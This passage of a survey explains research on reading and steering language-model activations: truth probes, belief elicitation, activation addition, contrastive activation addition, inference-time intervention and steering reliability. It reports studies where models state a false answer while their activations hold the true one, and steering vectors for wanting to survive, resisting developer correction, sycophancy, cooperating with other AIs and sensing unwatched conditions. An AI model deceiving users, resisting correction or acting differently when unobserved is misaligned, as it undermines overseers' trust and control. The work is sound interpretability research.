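Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, asked how much the truth direction turns when a passage comes before a statement. They told a model to write a text that supported the statement and another that refuted it, and subtracted the activation for the false text from the activation for the true one. They did this with and without the passage and measured the angle between the two differences. In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the differences were almost perpendicular in early layers. The angle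 shrank in the middle layers without reaching zero, then stayed level or grew again, depending on the data.

The difference vector rotated more when a passage contradicted what the model had learned in training than when it agreed. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, contradicting passages rotated it 13 to 22 degrees more than various kinds of random text did. In the smallest model, SmolLM3-3B, the margin was only 2 to 5 degrees.

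These angles probably don't measure truth in particular. Changing a statement's label from true to false would reverse both differences and leave the angle between them unchanged, so the angles would be the same even if every label in the data were wrong. They measure how a passage changes the contrast between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it, which is again close to what the model is about to write. Adarsh and colleagues found that adding this contrast to the activations reliably flipped the output, so it does affect behaviour. But the size of the angle had no consistent relation to how much a passage changed the model's probabilities for "True" and "False".

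### Noticing an error and avoiding it

A probe can also detect the false context instead of the correct answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. The clean and corrupted versions form a contrast pair because they share the problem and the next question. Across five models, the best probes distinguished the two versions with AUROCs of 0.985 to 0.997.

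They then tested whether, among the corrupted versions alone, a higher score meant that the final answer was more likely to be wrong. It did not, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. The models' stated confidence was no better, because nearly all the values were at one end of the scale or the other, and answers at both ends were wrong about equally often.

Goel and colleagues describe this as a gap between knowing and saying. A less striking explanation is that they trained the probe to detect inserted errors, so it gives almost every corrupted text a high score, and those scores vary too little to rank the texts. The models were also poor at the task, and those without extended reasoning answered only 23 to 31 percent of the clean problems correctly. Some of the signal may come from the wrong numbers themselves, although a probe trained on four kinds of error still detected a fifth kind with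 an AUROC above 0.91.

When the models regenerated the corrupted step, the share of problems that the probe flagged fell from at least 96 percent to between 32 and 39 percent. The number of correct final answers did not rise correspondingly, because the regenerated steps made right answers wrong nearly as often as they corrected wrong ones.

### Asking the model

All these methods require access to a model's activations. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) studied how much plain questions can reveal without that access. They gave nine models hundreds of cases from three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and how social science experiments turned out. For each case they used 16 separate prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to accept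 a bet at given odds.

They then tried to explain all 16 outputs with one hidden number per case, the degree of belief. In their model of the decisions, a higher degree of belief always makes an action such as betting more likely. If a bet wins two points when the event happens and loses one when it doesn't, a consistent agent should accept it whenever its degree of belief is above one third.

In the most capable models, a degree of belief inferred from some outputs predicted the other outputs well, scoring 0.8 to 0.95 on a generalisation of AUROC. Asking these models for a probability worked almost as well as inferring it from many outputs, and that single answer accounted for over 90 percent of the predictive performance above chance. The stated probability accounted for much less in weak models, whose decisions also changed more when the same choice was presented as a bet or as a threshold.

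This supports asking the model first, at least when it is capable and has no reason to answer falsely. But Smolin and Wilder inferred the beliefs entirely from what the models wrote, so a model that consistently wrote falsehoods would seem to believe them. In Bob's contexts, Mallen and colleagues' models would state Bob's answer as if they believed it, and only the probes could show that the activations also contained Alice's answer.

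Even without deception, a model may not have one answer for a probe to find. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several independent lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. Typically, about half of the variation in the probabilities came from which line of reasoning preceded the question, even though the weights and the facts of the case stayed the same.

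## Steering a model with the difference between paired prompts

Unlike a probe, a steering vector can change a model's answers. Using one is called activation steering. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, and researchers can switch it off at any time.

### One addition

The usual formula is

h′ = h + a(m⁺ − m⁻).

Here h is the activation for a token at a chosen layer. The vectors m⁺ and m⁻ are the average activations for the two sides of the contrast at the same layer, and their difference is the steering vector. The number a is the steering strength. The later layers receive h′ instead of h.

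Suppose two friendly texts have the activations (3, 1) and (1, 3), and two hostile ones have (−1, 1) and (−3, 3). The averages are (2, 2) and (−2, 2), so the steering vector is (4, 0). The model now has to continue "I hate you because", which has the activation (−1, 3). Suppose also that the later layers apply the logistic function to the first coordinate to get the probability of a friendly next word.

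| Strength a | What steering adds | New activation | Probability of a friendly word |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (−2, 0) | (−3, 3) | 0.05 |
| 0 | (0, 0) | (−1, 3) | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | (2, 0) | (1, 3) | 0.73 |
| 5 | (20, 0) | (19, 3) | Almost 1 |

A negative strength pushes the model away from the behaviour. A very high strength works in this example, but it produces a first coordinate of 19, far outside the range of the original texts, and real models often produce nonsense when researchers push them that far. Researchers can choose the strength by trying many values. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) kept strengths that changed how often a model flattered the user and left no more than 10 percent of answers fitting neither category.

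The layer determines what kind of feature the vector can contain and how much processing is left to act on it. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) found that in GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, a vector for love worked best at layer 6 and a more abstract one for conspiracy theories worked best at layer 23. Wang and colleagues tried every layer of Llama-3.1-8B for their word-guessing vectors and chose layer 11, with a strength of 1.7.

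Researchers can add the vector to the start of the prompt, to every token the model writes, or only to the latest token. Turner and colleagues found that adding it at later positions in the prompt steered the model more strongly, but that adding it at the last position broke the model's syntax. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* reports that, on two newer models, adding the vector only to the latest token at each step worked better than adding it to every token. The best position therefore seems to depend on the model and the vector.

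### Activation Addition

Turner and colleagues used the simplest possible contrast, a single pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate". Their method, Activation Addition, has four steps:

1. Add spaces to the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on both and record the activations at one layer.
3. Subtract the second prompt's activations from the first's, token by token, and multiply by the strength.
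4. Add the results to the activations at the start of the user's prompt, and let the model continue.

With this pair, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Adding the activations for "Love" without subtracting those for "Hate" had little effect. For topics with no natural opposite, the second prompt could be blank. When added at the best layer, a vector made from "weddings" and a blank prompt raised the share of continuations that mentioned weddings from about 2 percent to over 90 percent. The vector had a negligible effect on the model's answers to unrelated factual questions.

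Turner and colleagues then used the love-hate vector on Meta's OPT and Llama 3 8B to reverse the sentiment of film reviews. The percentages are the share of continuations whose sentiment was the opposite of the start of the review.

| Model | Positive to negative | Negative to positive |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, no steering | 17.5% | 44.5% |
| OPT, steered | 43.2% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, no steering | 13.8% | 41.7% |
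| Llama 3 8B, steered | 26.8% | 66.9% |

The steered text was less fluent. On Llama 3, steering towards positive sentiment raised the text's perplexity, as measured by another model, from 6.1 to 15.2. The same vector reduced a toxicity score by 16 percent on OPT but only 5 percent on Llama 3.

Adding a steering vector affects the model differently from inserting a word into the prompt. Turner and colleagues compared the two by putting "weddings" in front of various sentences. Both methods made sentences about weddings easier for the model to predict, with the inserted word lowering perplexity by 11 percent and the vector by 12.5 percent. But the inserted word raised perplexity on unrelated sentences by 13 percent, while the vector left it almost unchanged. They also found that adding the difference between the layer-20 activations for "Anger" and "Calm" made the text angry, while adding the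 difference between the two words' embeddings at the same layer had at most a very small effect. The model's earlier layers had therefore contributed most of what made the vector work.

The most striking examples are selected successes, because Turner and colleagues tried various pairs until they found ones that worked, and showed the best of the first three continuations for each. Some vectors also failed on another model. The vector made by subtracting "The Eiffel Tower is in France" from "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" led GPT-2-XL to produce text directing tourists to the Vatican, but Llama-1-13B's text still directed them to Paris.

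### Contrastive Activation Addition

The difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate" reflects everything that distinguishes the two words, including differences irrelevant to the intended behavior. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs of multiple-choice prompts. The prompts in each pair are identical except for the final answer letter. In one question, a user asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak more informally. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations at the answer letter.

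Panickssery and colleagues made vectors for seven behaviours and gave them all the same length. They added each vector at every token position after the user's prompt. On Llama 2 7B Chat, layer 13 and its neighbours worked best. A vector from layer 13 also worked at other layers, and sometimes worked better at earlier ones, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. By then the model may already have used the information that the vector changes.

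The table gives results for Llama 2 13B Chat, steered at layer 13 with strengths of −1, 0 and 1. Each number is the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, over 50 questions not used to make the vector.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Accepting correction by developers | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
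| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Wanting to survive | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Six of the seven vectors worked in both directions, but adding the sycophancy vector slightly reduced sycophancy. Steering also added to the effect of written instructions. An instruction to accept correction raised the probability of an answer that did so from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the vector raised it further to 0.93.

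A vector made from single letters might only teach the model to pick letters, so Panickssery and colleagues also asked Llama 2 7B Chat open questions and had GPT-4 rate the answers on a ten-point scale. Adding the vector for immediate rewards raised the average rating from 1.65 to 4.38, and adding the sycophancy vector raised it from 0.58 to 1.26. The refusal vector made almost no difference in either direction, so success on multiple-choice questions did not guarantee success in ordinary text. The sycophancy vector did better in the 7B model's open answers than on the other model's multiple-choice questions.

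Panickssery and colleagues describe the effect on general knowledge as small. They used questions with two options, so guessing would give the correct answer a probability of 0.5. The unsteered 13B model gave it an average probability of 0.63, and with steering the average ranged from 0.57 to 0.65. The lowest value came from subtracting the hallucination vector, which reduced the model's margin over guessing by almost half.

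Contrastive activation addition is still a standard baseline. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses a version that takes activations from the second-to-last token of each text and adds a unit-length vector at every position.

### Representation engineering

Researchers can ask the model for opposite traits instead of writing two answers. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) made two versions of each of a set of ordinary requests from an instruction dataset, one starting with "Give a truthful answer" and the other with "Give an untruthful answer". The rest of the text, including the response, was the same in both versions, and they compared the activations at each token of the response.

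They then reversed the sign of every second difference and took the top principal component of the differences. The reversal matters because principal component analysis measures variation around the average. Suppose the four differences are (1, 4), (1, 4), (−1, 4) and (−1, 4). The second coordinate is the consistent effect of the instruction, but it doesn't vary, so the top component is (1, 0), which is noise. Reversing the second and fourth differences gives (1, 4), (−1, −4), (−1, 4) and (1, −4). The second coordinate now varies most, and the top component is (0, 1).

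Zou and colleagues call the result a reading vector, because they also used it to monitor models for honesty and other properties. For steering, they compared it with several alternatives on TruthfulQA, where the model had to give the true answer a higher probability than every false one.

| Method | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 13B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Variant of Activation Addition | 33.7% | 38.8% |
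| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |
| Small trained matrices | 42.3% | 47.5% |

Researchers compute a new contrast vector for each question, whereas they use the same reading vector for all of them. The model processes each question under both instructions, and researchers add the difference between the two sets of activations. This needs more than three times as much computation. To avoid the extra computation, Zou and colleagues attached small matrices to the model and trained them to imitate the contrast vector's effect.

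Most of the improvement therefore came from methods that adapt to the question. The fixed vector, which is closest to the formula above, gained 3.1 points on the smaller model and 6.5 on the larger. Even so, the contrast between the two instructions raised accuracy, whereas Zou and colleagues report that simply telling the models to be more truthful did not.

### Inference-time intervention

The methods so far change a layer's whole activation. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, changed only selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information from one token to another. They used 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, which gives several true and several false answers to each question. The method works as follows:

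1. Record the output of every attention head at the last token of each answer.
2. Train a separate probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones, and keep the 48 heads with the most accurate probes.
3. For each of these heads, find the direction from the average false answer to the average true one.
4. Each time the model writes a token, move the head's output along this direction by a × σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it.

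With a strength of 15 and a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, the output moves by 3. The best single head in LLaMA-7B had a probe accuracy of 83.3 percent, while many heads were no better than chance. Changing only the selected heads gave a score of 42.3 percent, compared with 35.4 percent for changing all of them, with each approach at its best strength.

This score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, since a model could otherwise get a perfect score by always declining to comment. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions, the intervention doubled the score from 32.5 to 65.1 percent. On Vicuna, a similar model, the score rose from 51.5 to 74.0 percent. The effect on plain LLaMA-7B was smaller. When each method could use only 5 percent of the questions, that model scored 43.5 percent with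 steering, 49.5 percent with solved examples in the prompt, and 51.4 percent with both.

Li and colleagues also compared different directions on LLaMA-7B, each at its own best strength.

| Direction | Score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
| CCS | 33.4% |
| Probe's own direction | 34.8% |
| Difference in means | 42.3% |

Steering with the difference in means gained almost three times as much as steering with the probe's own direction. Marks and Tegmark later saw the same advantage when they edited truth values, and EleutherAI's proof about the worst case may explain it.

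### What steering adds to a probe's accuracy

If adding a direction to a model's activations changes the output in the expected way, the model's later layers must respond to something along that direction. A probe's accuracy cannot show this. Zou and colleagues fitted several directions to the same pairs of situations, which differed in how pleasant they were. Logistic regression was the most accurate at telling the situations apart, but adding its direction changed the model's writing little or not at all. The difference in means told them apart well and was also effective at changing the writing.

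Adding any large enough vector changes a model's output, so researchers also need to compare a steering vector with random ones. In Li and colleagues' experiments, steering along a random direction gained less than 1 point. When Turner and colleagues added random vectors of the same length as the anger vector at strength 1 to GPT-2-XL, the text did not noticeably change in character. These comparisons make it unlikely that the steering vectors worked just by disturbing the model.

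But a successful vector doesn't necessarily represent the concept that researchers named it after. The love-hate vector made film reviews more positive and reduced toxic language, neither of which has much to do with love, so it may represent general pleasantness. Vectors can also have odd side effects. The wedding vector made "bride" and "marry" more likely, as expected, but also "OG" and "08".

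The vector from inference-time intervention could represent caution as well as truth. TruthfulQA asks about misconceptions, on which a cautious answer is often the truthful one, and stronger steering made LLaMA-7B answer "I have no comment" more often. The share of Vicuna's answers that were informative, calculated by dividing its combined score by its truthfulness score, fell from about 93 to 84 percent with steering. Caution probably isn't the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues also tested the vector on two sets of ordinary factual questions, where LLaMA-7B had to prefer the correct answer to a plausible false one. Accuracy rose from 46.6 to 51.3 percent on one and from 89.6 to 91.1 percent on the other.

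Steering also doesn't show that the model normally relies on the direction. At strength 10, which Turner and colleagues needed for angry text, the anger vector was nearly ten times as long as the activations they added it to. The model may process such unusual activations differently from those produced by ordinary text. Removing the direction, as in amnesic probing, is a better test. Zou and colleagues found that the difference between "Love" and "Hate" could detect pleasant situations and steer the model towards them, but removing it did not noticeably reduce accuracy.

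### Input optimisation

All four methods need contrasting texts, which *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) calls an inherent limitation of existing steering methods. A search can at least find text that has the same effect as a steering vector. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, Akar (2026) started from a steering vector and searched for words that would reproduce its effect when added to the end of a prompt.

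The vector came from German texts and their English counterparts, and made a model answer English questions in German. Akar added it at four layers, to the formatting tokens between the user's message and the model's reply, and recorded the resulting activations as a target. The search started from a suffix of 20 meaningless tokens. Each of its 250 steps estimated which replacements would bring the activations closer to the target, tried 512 versions of the suffix that each changed one token, and kept the one with the smallest squared distance to the target, summed over the layers and tokens.

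Akar first searched for a separate suffix for each of 30 questions. With these suffixes, Gemma-2-2B answered in German in 86.7 percent of cases, two Qwen3 models in 96.7 percent and Llama-3.2-3B in 100 percent. On Gemma-2-2B, adding the vector itself at the same tokens had worked in 90 percent of cases, so the suffixes lost little of its effect. Searching instead for a suffix that made the reply begin with a particular German sentence worked in only 36.7 percent of cases.

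A single suffix that worked for many questions was harder to find. Akar fitted one to 20 questions on Gemma-2-2B, and it worked on 73.3 percent of 30 new questions. On the larger Gemma-2-9B, the same suffix worked on only 5 percent of the original 20. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the suffix as fluent text halfway through the search, success rose to 96.7 percent on the new questions and to 100 percent on the larger model. A readable suffix may simply be closer to a request for an answer in German, which any of these models could understand.

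The search still requires contrast pairs to produce the vector it imitates. But once it finds a suffix, the prompt with and without that suffix forms a new contrast pair that nobody wrote by hand. Akar took the difference between the two prompts' activations, averaged it over the 30 questions and used the result as a steering vector. At strength 2, the vector made Gemma-2-2B answer in German in 80 percent of cases, though these were the same questions used to find the suffixes.

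## How reliably steering vectors work

Most of the steering results so far are averages over many questions. An average can rise even if the vector pushes the model's answers to some questions the wrong way, which matters to anyone who relies on steering to make a model honest in a particular case. Tan, Chanin and colleagues therefore measured the effect on each question separately in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024).

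### Steering one question at a time

One study applied contrastive activation addition to Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, using 40 datasets of questions with two possible answers. The datasets cover political views, personality traits, and behaviours such as seeking power or accepting correction. For each dataset, the study used 40 percent of the questions to make a vector, 10 percent to choose settings such as the layer, and the remaining half to test the vector.

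A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Tan and colleagues subtracted the logit of the other answer from the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour. A logit difference of 2 means that the answer that shows the behaviour is about 7.4 times as probable as the other. They computed this difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is the steerability. The table gives invented logit differences for three questions at three strengths.

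| Question | Strength −1 | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average | −0.33 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 1 |

The vector appears to work on average, but it makes the behaviour less likely on question C. Tan and colleagues call such questions anti-steerable. They found some for every behaviour, and in several datasets almost half of the questions were anti-steerable. Steerability could also fall into two clusters, as it did for the preference for immediate rewards, a behaviour on which Panickssery and colleagues had reported clear average effects in both directions.

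Some behaviours hardly responded to steering. Tan and colleagues tried every layer again for the datasets where steering worked worst, and the best layer was almost always the one they had already used, so a poor choice of layer does not explain the failures.

### Answer letters and "Yes"

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues randomised which letter, and in some datasets which of "Yes" and "No", stood for the behaviour, but a vector often still worked much better when one particular letter or word stood for it.

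Suppose adding a vector raises the logit difference in favour of the behaviour by 0.5, and also raises "Yes" relative to "No" by 1.5. The steerability is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 on questions where "Yes" shows the behaviour, and 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 on questions where "No" does. If there are equal numbers of each kind of question, the average steerability is 0.5 and half of the questions are anti-steerable.

Most datasets were easier to steer towards "Yes", but they did not share a preference between "A" and "B". For example, the vector for accepting a neutral new goal worked better when option B matched the behaviour, while the vector for a model's awareness of being a language model worked better when option A did. The letter and the answer word explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

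This bias affects how far steering changes the answer, so researchers can't correct it by adjusting the model's initial preference for a letter. More balancing would not help either, since the training pairs were already balanced. Open-ended replies have no answer letter, so some of the problem may be specific to multiple-choice tests. But Tan and colleagues expect other biases of this type to exist, and a bias towards a certain tone or phrasing would be harder to notice.

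### When the prompt changes

Researchers usually make a vector with one prompt and use it with others. Tan and colleagues made vectors with an ordinary prompt, then tested them after a user had told the model to show or avoid the behaviour. In the dataset about whether a model thinks humans are watching it, for instance, the user's instruction was "You believe you are not being watched by humans" or its opposite. They also made vectors under a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that encouraged the behaviour and tested them with a user who discouraged it, and the reverse.

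Behaviours that were easy to steer under the original prompt usually stayed easy when the prompt changed. The rank correlation between steerability before and after the change was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen, where 1 means the datasets keep exactly the same order. Rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the effect, because it would still be 1 if every vector lost half its strength. On average, the vectors became weaker, especially on Qwen.

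Tan and colleagues compared individual prompt changes by dividing the steerability of the transferred vector by that of a vector made under the new prompt. If the two are 0.6 and 0.8, the transferred vector keeps 75 percent of the possible effect. This share tended to be lower when the two prompts made the unsteered model behave differently, although the rank correlation was weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). This is inconvenient because people mostly want steering to produce behaviour that a model does not already show.

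Mostly the same datasets were easy to steer on both Llama and Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.769, even though the models differ in size, architecture and training data. When a vector fails, the reason therefore probably lies largely in the behaviour or the questions that represent it, rather than in the model.

### Pairs that agree and pairs that do not

Braun (2025), in the University of Tübingen master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause of this unreliability in the activations used to compute the vectors. Braun used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 similar datasets, with 250 pairs to make each vector and 500 other questions to test it. Steering shifted the model in the wrong direction on about a third of the test questions, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 percent between datasets.

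Very different sets of pairs can have the same average difference, and so give the same steering vector. Braun measured how well the pairs in a set agree by averaging the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector. The two sets below are invented.

| Set | Differences of the four pairs | Steering vector | Cosine similarities | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
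| Aligned | (2, 0.5), (2, −0.5), (2, 0.5), (2, −0.5) | (2, 0) | 0.97, 0.97, 0.97, 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Scattered | (5, 3), (5, −3), (−1, 3), (−1, −3) | (2, 0) | 0.86, 0.86, −0.32, −0.32 | 0.27 |

Suppose that new questions resemble these pairs, and that a question's logit difference rises when its activation moves along that question's own difference. The effect of steering is then the dot product of the question's difference and the steering vector, computed like a probe's score. For the aligned set, adding (2, 0) raises every logit difference by 4. For the scattered set, the changes are +10, +10, −2 and −2. Their average is also 4, but steering lowers the logit difference for half of the questions.

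In Braun's experiments, datasets whose differences agreed more had larger average steering effects and fewer anti-steerable questions, and both correlations were statistically significant. In the six hardest datasets to steer, many of the differences were close to perpendicular to the vector. Differences that disagree also partly cancel when averaged, so the vector is short compared with them.

Agreement is easy to check because researchers can compute it before steering the model. It also affects how many pairs they need. For most datasets, a vector built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500 pairs, and the datasets that were easiest to steer generally reached that level with fewer.

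### Separation along the vector

Braun's other predictor is how well the vector separates the two sides of the contrast. Take the positions of all activations along the vector, and scale them so that the texts that show the behaviour average 1 and the others average −1. The discriminability index, d′, divides the distance between these averages by the typical spread within a group:

d′ = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ √(mean of the two variances).

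If the group means are 2 apart, d′ is 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 when both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 1 when the standard deviation is 2. For bell-shaped groups, these correspond to AUROCs of about 0.998 and 0.76. A higher d′ was also associated with larger effects and fewer anti-steerable questions.

Braun concluded that steering is unreliable when a single straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Logistic regression could separate the two sides with little overlap even for behaviours that were hard to steer, but this is weak evidence that a better direction was available. Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations that the classifier had trained on, and a linear probe can fit almost any division of so small a set.

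*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) tested measures of the same type on artificial data, where the true feature is known. The measures correlated strongly with how closely the recovered direction matched the true one. This supports Braun's explanation, but only for data constructed to have a true direction.

A steering vector can be unreliable even when the differences from its contrast pairs agree closely. Braun built the pairs in seven ways, some with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour and some with five solved examples. Adding instructions or examples made the differences agree much more but did not make steering more reliable. The vectors for one behaviour could be almost perpendicular, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they worked about equally well on average. With each type of prompt, steering moved 29 to 43 percent of the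 questions the wrong way.

When the same instructions appear in every pair, they probably add nearly the same vector to every difference, including components unrelated to the behaviour. The differences then agree more because the pairs share a confound. Agreement between differences is therefore a better guide to which behaviours are easy to steer than to which way of building pairs is best.

### Steering against a plain request

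Prompting, or simply asking for the change, is an easier way to change a model's output. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or terms related to a certain field. The comparison used the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. Each method had to make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions.

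Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the ratings, which a low rating lowers more than it would an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 ÷ (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0. Wu and colleagues also tested how well the methods detect a concept in a text.

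| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Best fine-tuning method | not tested | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction both to detect a concept and to make the model write about it. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to split activations into many features. The sparse autoencoder's low score may partly reflect poor descriptions of those features, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

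The difference in means was the best detector, but at steering it scored only about a quarter as high as prompting. Prompting's score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger one, while the difference in means stayed at 0.24. Stronger steering always made the answers less relevant to the instruction.

These vectors may have been at a disadvantage because they did not come from close contrast pairs. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts that contained the concept, and Gemma wrote the texts without it in response to a separate set of instructions. The difference in means could therefore include GPT-4o mini's style and the topics of its instructions as well as the concept.

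### A topic inside the vector

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how much such a confound can degrade steering vectors. They sorted the instructions for ten AxBench concepts into five topics, then made vectors from two training sets of equal size. One set had the natural mixture of topics, while about 90 percent of the examples in the other shared a topic.

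Xenos and colleagues made the basic vector by taking the average activation for one concept and subtracting the grand mean, which is the average of all the concepts' averages. With the natural mixture, this vector scored 0.565 on the AxBench scale. With the shared topic, it scored 0.306, and its cosine similarity with the topic direction was 0.849, so it mostly represented the topic. When they deleted the topic direction, using their knowledge of which examples belonged to the topic, the score rose to 0.583, so the topic accounted for the whole loss.

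Their own method, contrastive covariance steering, reached 0.543 without any topic labels. It uses the fact that texts about other concepts also vary in topic:

1. Subtract the grand mean from every activation.
2. Find the directions along which the target concept's activations lie far from zero and those of the other concepts lie close to it. For each direction, this means taking the average squared position of the target's activations and subtracting r times the same average for the other concepts.
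3. Keep the k directions with the highest values, which are the top eigenvectors of a matrix, and discard the part of the basic vector that lies outside them.

In an invented example, each text has two coordinates. The first is 1 if the text has the concept and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the text is about sport and −1 otherwise. Nine tenths of the target's texts and half of the others are about sport, and the grand mean is (0, 0). The target's average is then (1, 0.8), so the basic vector has a large sport component. The table shows what remains if the method keeps one direction, with each vector scaled so that its first coordinate is 1.

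| Method | Direction of the vector | Cosine similarity with sport |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | (1, 0.80) | 0.62 |
| r = 1 | (1, 0.55) | 0.48 |
| r = 10 | (1, 0.08) | 0.08 |

The number r determines how strongly the method avoids directions along which the other concepts vary. Xenos and colleagues chose r and k separately for each concept, and using the same values for every concept lowered the AxBench scores by 0.14 to 0.19. The method also needs labelled texts for several other concepts, although five to ten were enough for most of the benefit.

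This method can remove a confound only if the confound also varies among the texts about other concepts. If every text about the target concept were in French and all the others were in English, a vector for French would satisfy the objective just as well as a vector for the concept. Carefully chosen contrast pairs would still be necessary in that case.

### Weighting the examples by influence

An average also gives every example the same weight, even if some express the concept poorly. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) gave more weight to examples that seemed to define the concept best, although it weighted individual texts rather than pairs.

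They scored the texts with influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if a given text had counted slightly more in its training. They used these to estimate the change in the model's preference for a completion that contains the concept. For giraffes, for example, this could be the preference for "striding giraffe" over "soaring cloud" after a sentence about something tall outside a window. A text has high influence if training on it would strengthen this preference while having little effect on the model's other predictions.

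Dixon and colleagues standardised the scores at each layer and turned them into weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 1.22, 0 and −1.22 can give weights of 0.72, 0.21 and 0.06. If the three texts have positions of 4, 2 and 0 along some coordinate, their ordinary average is 2 and their weighted average is 3.3.

They used the weights in two existing methods that rescale and shift each coordinate instead of adding a fixed vector. One calculates these changes directly from the activations, and the other trains them at all layers together. In the main test, they tried to steer away from toxic language. The table also gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question.

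| Model and method | Toxic output, equal weights | Toxic output, influence weights | MMLU, equal weights | MMLU, influence weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, calculated | 8.3% | 3.1% | 52.4% | 43.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, trained | 9.5% | 1.8% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, calculated | 25.7% | 17.7% | 51.7% | 27.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained | 10.1% | 5.2% | 55.4% | 55.4% |

Weighting reduced toxicity every time. With the trained method, it did not reduce general knowledge, but with the calculated method, it lowered Llama's MMLU score to barely above chance.

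The results were less consistent elsewhere. With 32 training examples, weighting raised the calculated method's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 24.5 to 27.8 percent for Gemma and from 27.4 to 30.1 percent for Llama, but this advantage disappeared with 1,024 examples. When steering Llama to write about objects such as balloons or churches, the weighted version of the calculated method badly damaged the text and succeeded only 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 25.1 percent for equal weights. Influence weighting therefore looks useful for a broad concept such as toxicity, but it does not improve steering in general.

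### Prompting on later models

Xenos and colleagues repeated the comparison between steering and prompting on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Besides AxBench, they used TruthfulQA and tests of how strongly a model's writing expressed a personality trait or an emotion. The results for Gemma follow, with AxBench scored from 0 to 2 and the other tests from 0 to 100.

| Test | No steering | Prompting | Difference in means | Contrastive covariance |
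|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.5 | 71.9 | 84.8 | 92.2 |
| Personality | 60.7 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| Emotion | 23.2 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 89.4 |

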